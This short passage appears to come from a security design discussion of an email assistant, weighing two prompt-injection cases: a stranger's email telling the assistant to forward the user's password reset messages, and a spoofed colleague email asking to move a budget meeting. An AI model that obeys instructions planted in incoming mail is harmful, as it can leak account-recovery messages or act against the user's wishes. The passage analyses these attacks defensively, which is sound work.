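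Suppose a stranger sends an email telling this assistant to forward the user's password reset messages. The plan has no step for that, and if the assistant tried anyway, the user would see a request to send them to an unknown address. An attacker could also send a less suspicious email, posing as a colleague and saying that the budget meeting has to move to Friday. The assistant would propose the change, and the user would probably approve it because the assistant is meant to handle such requests.
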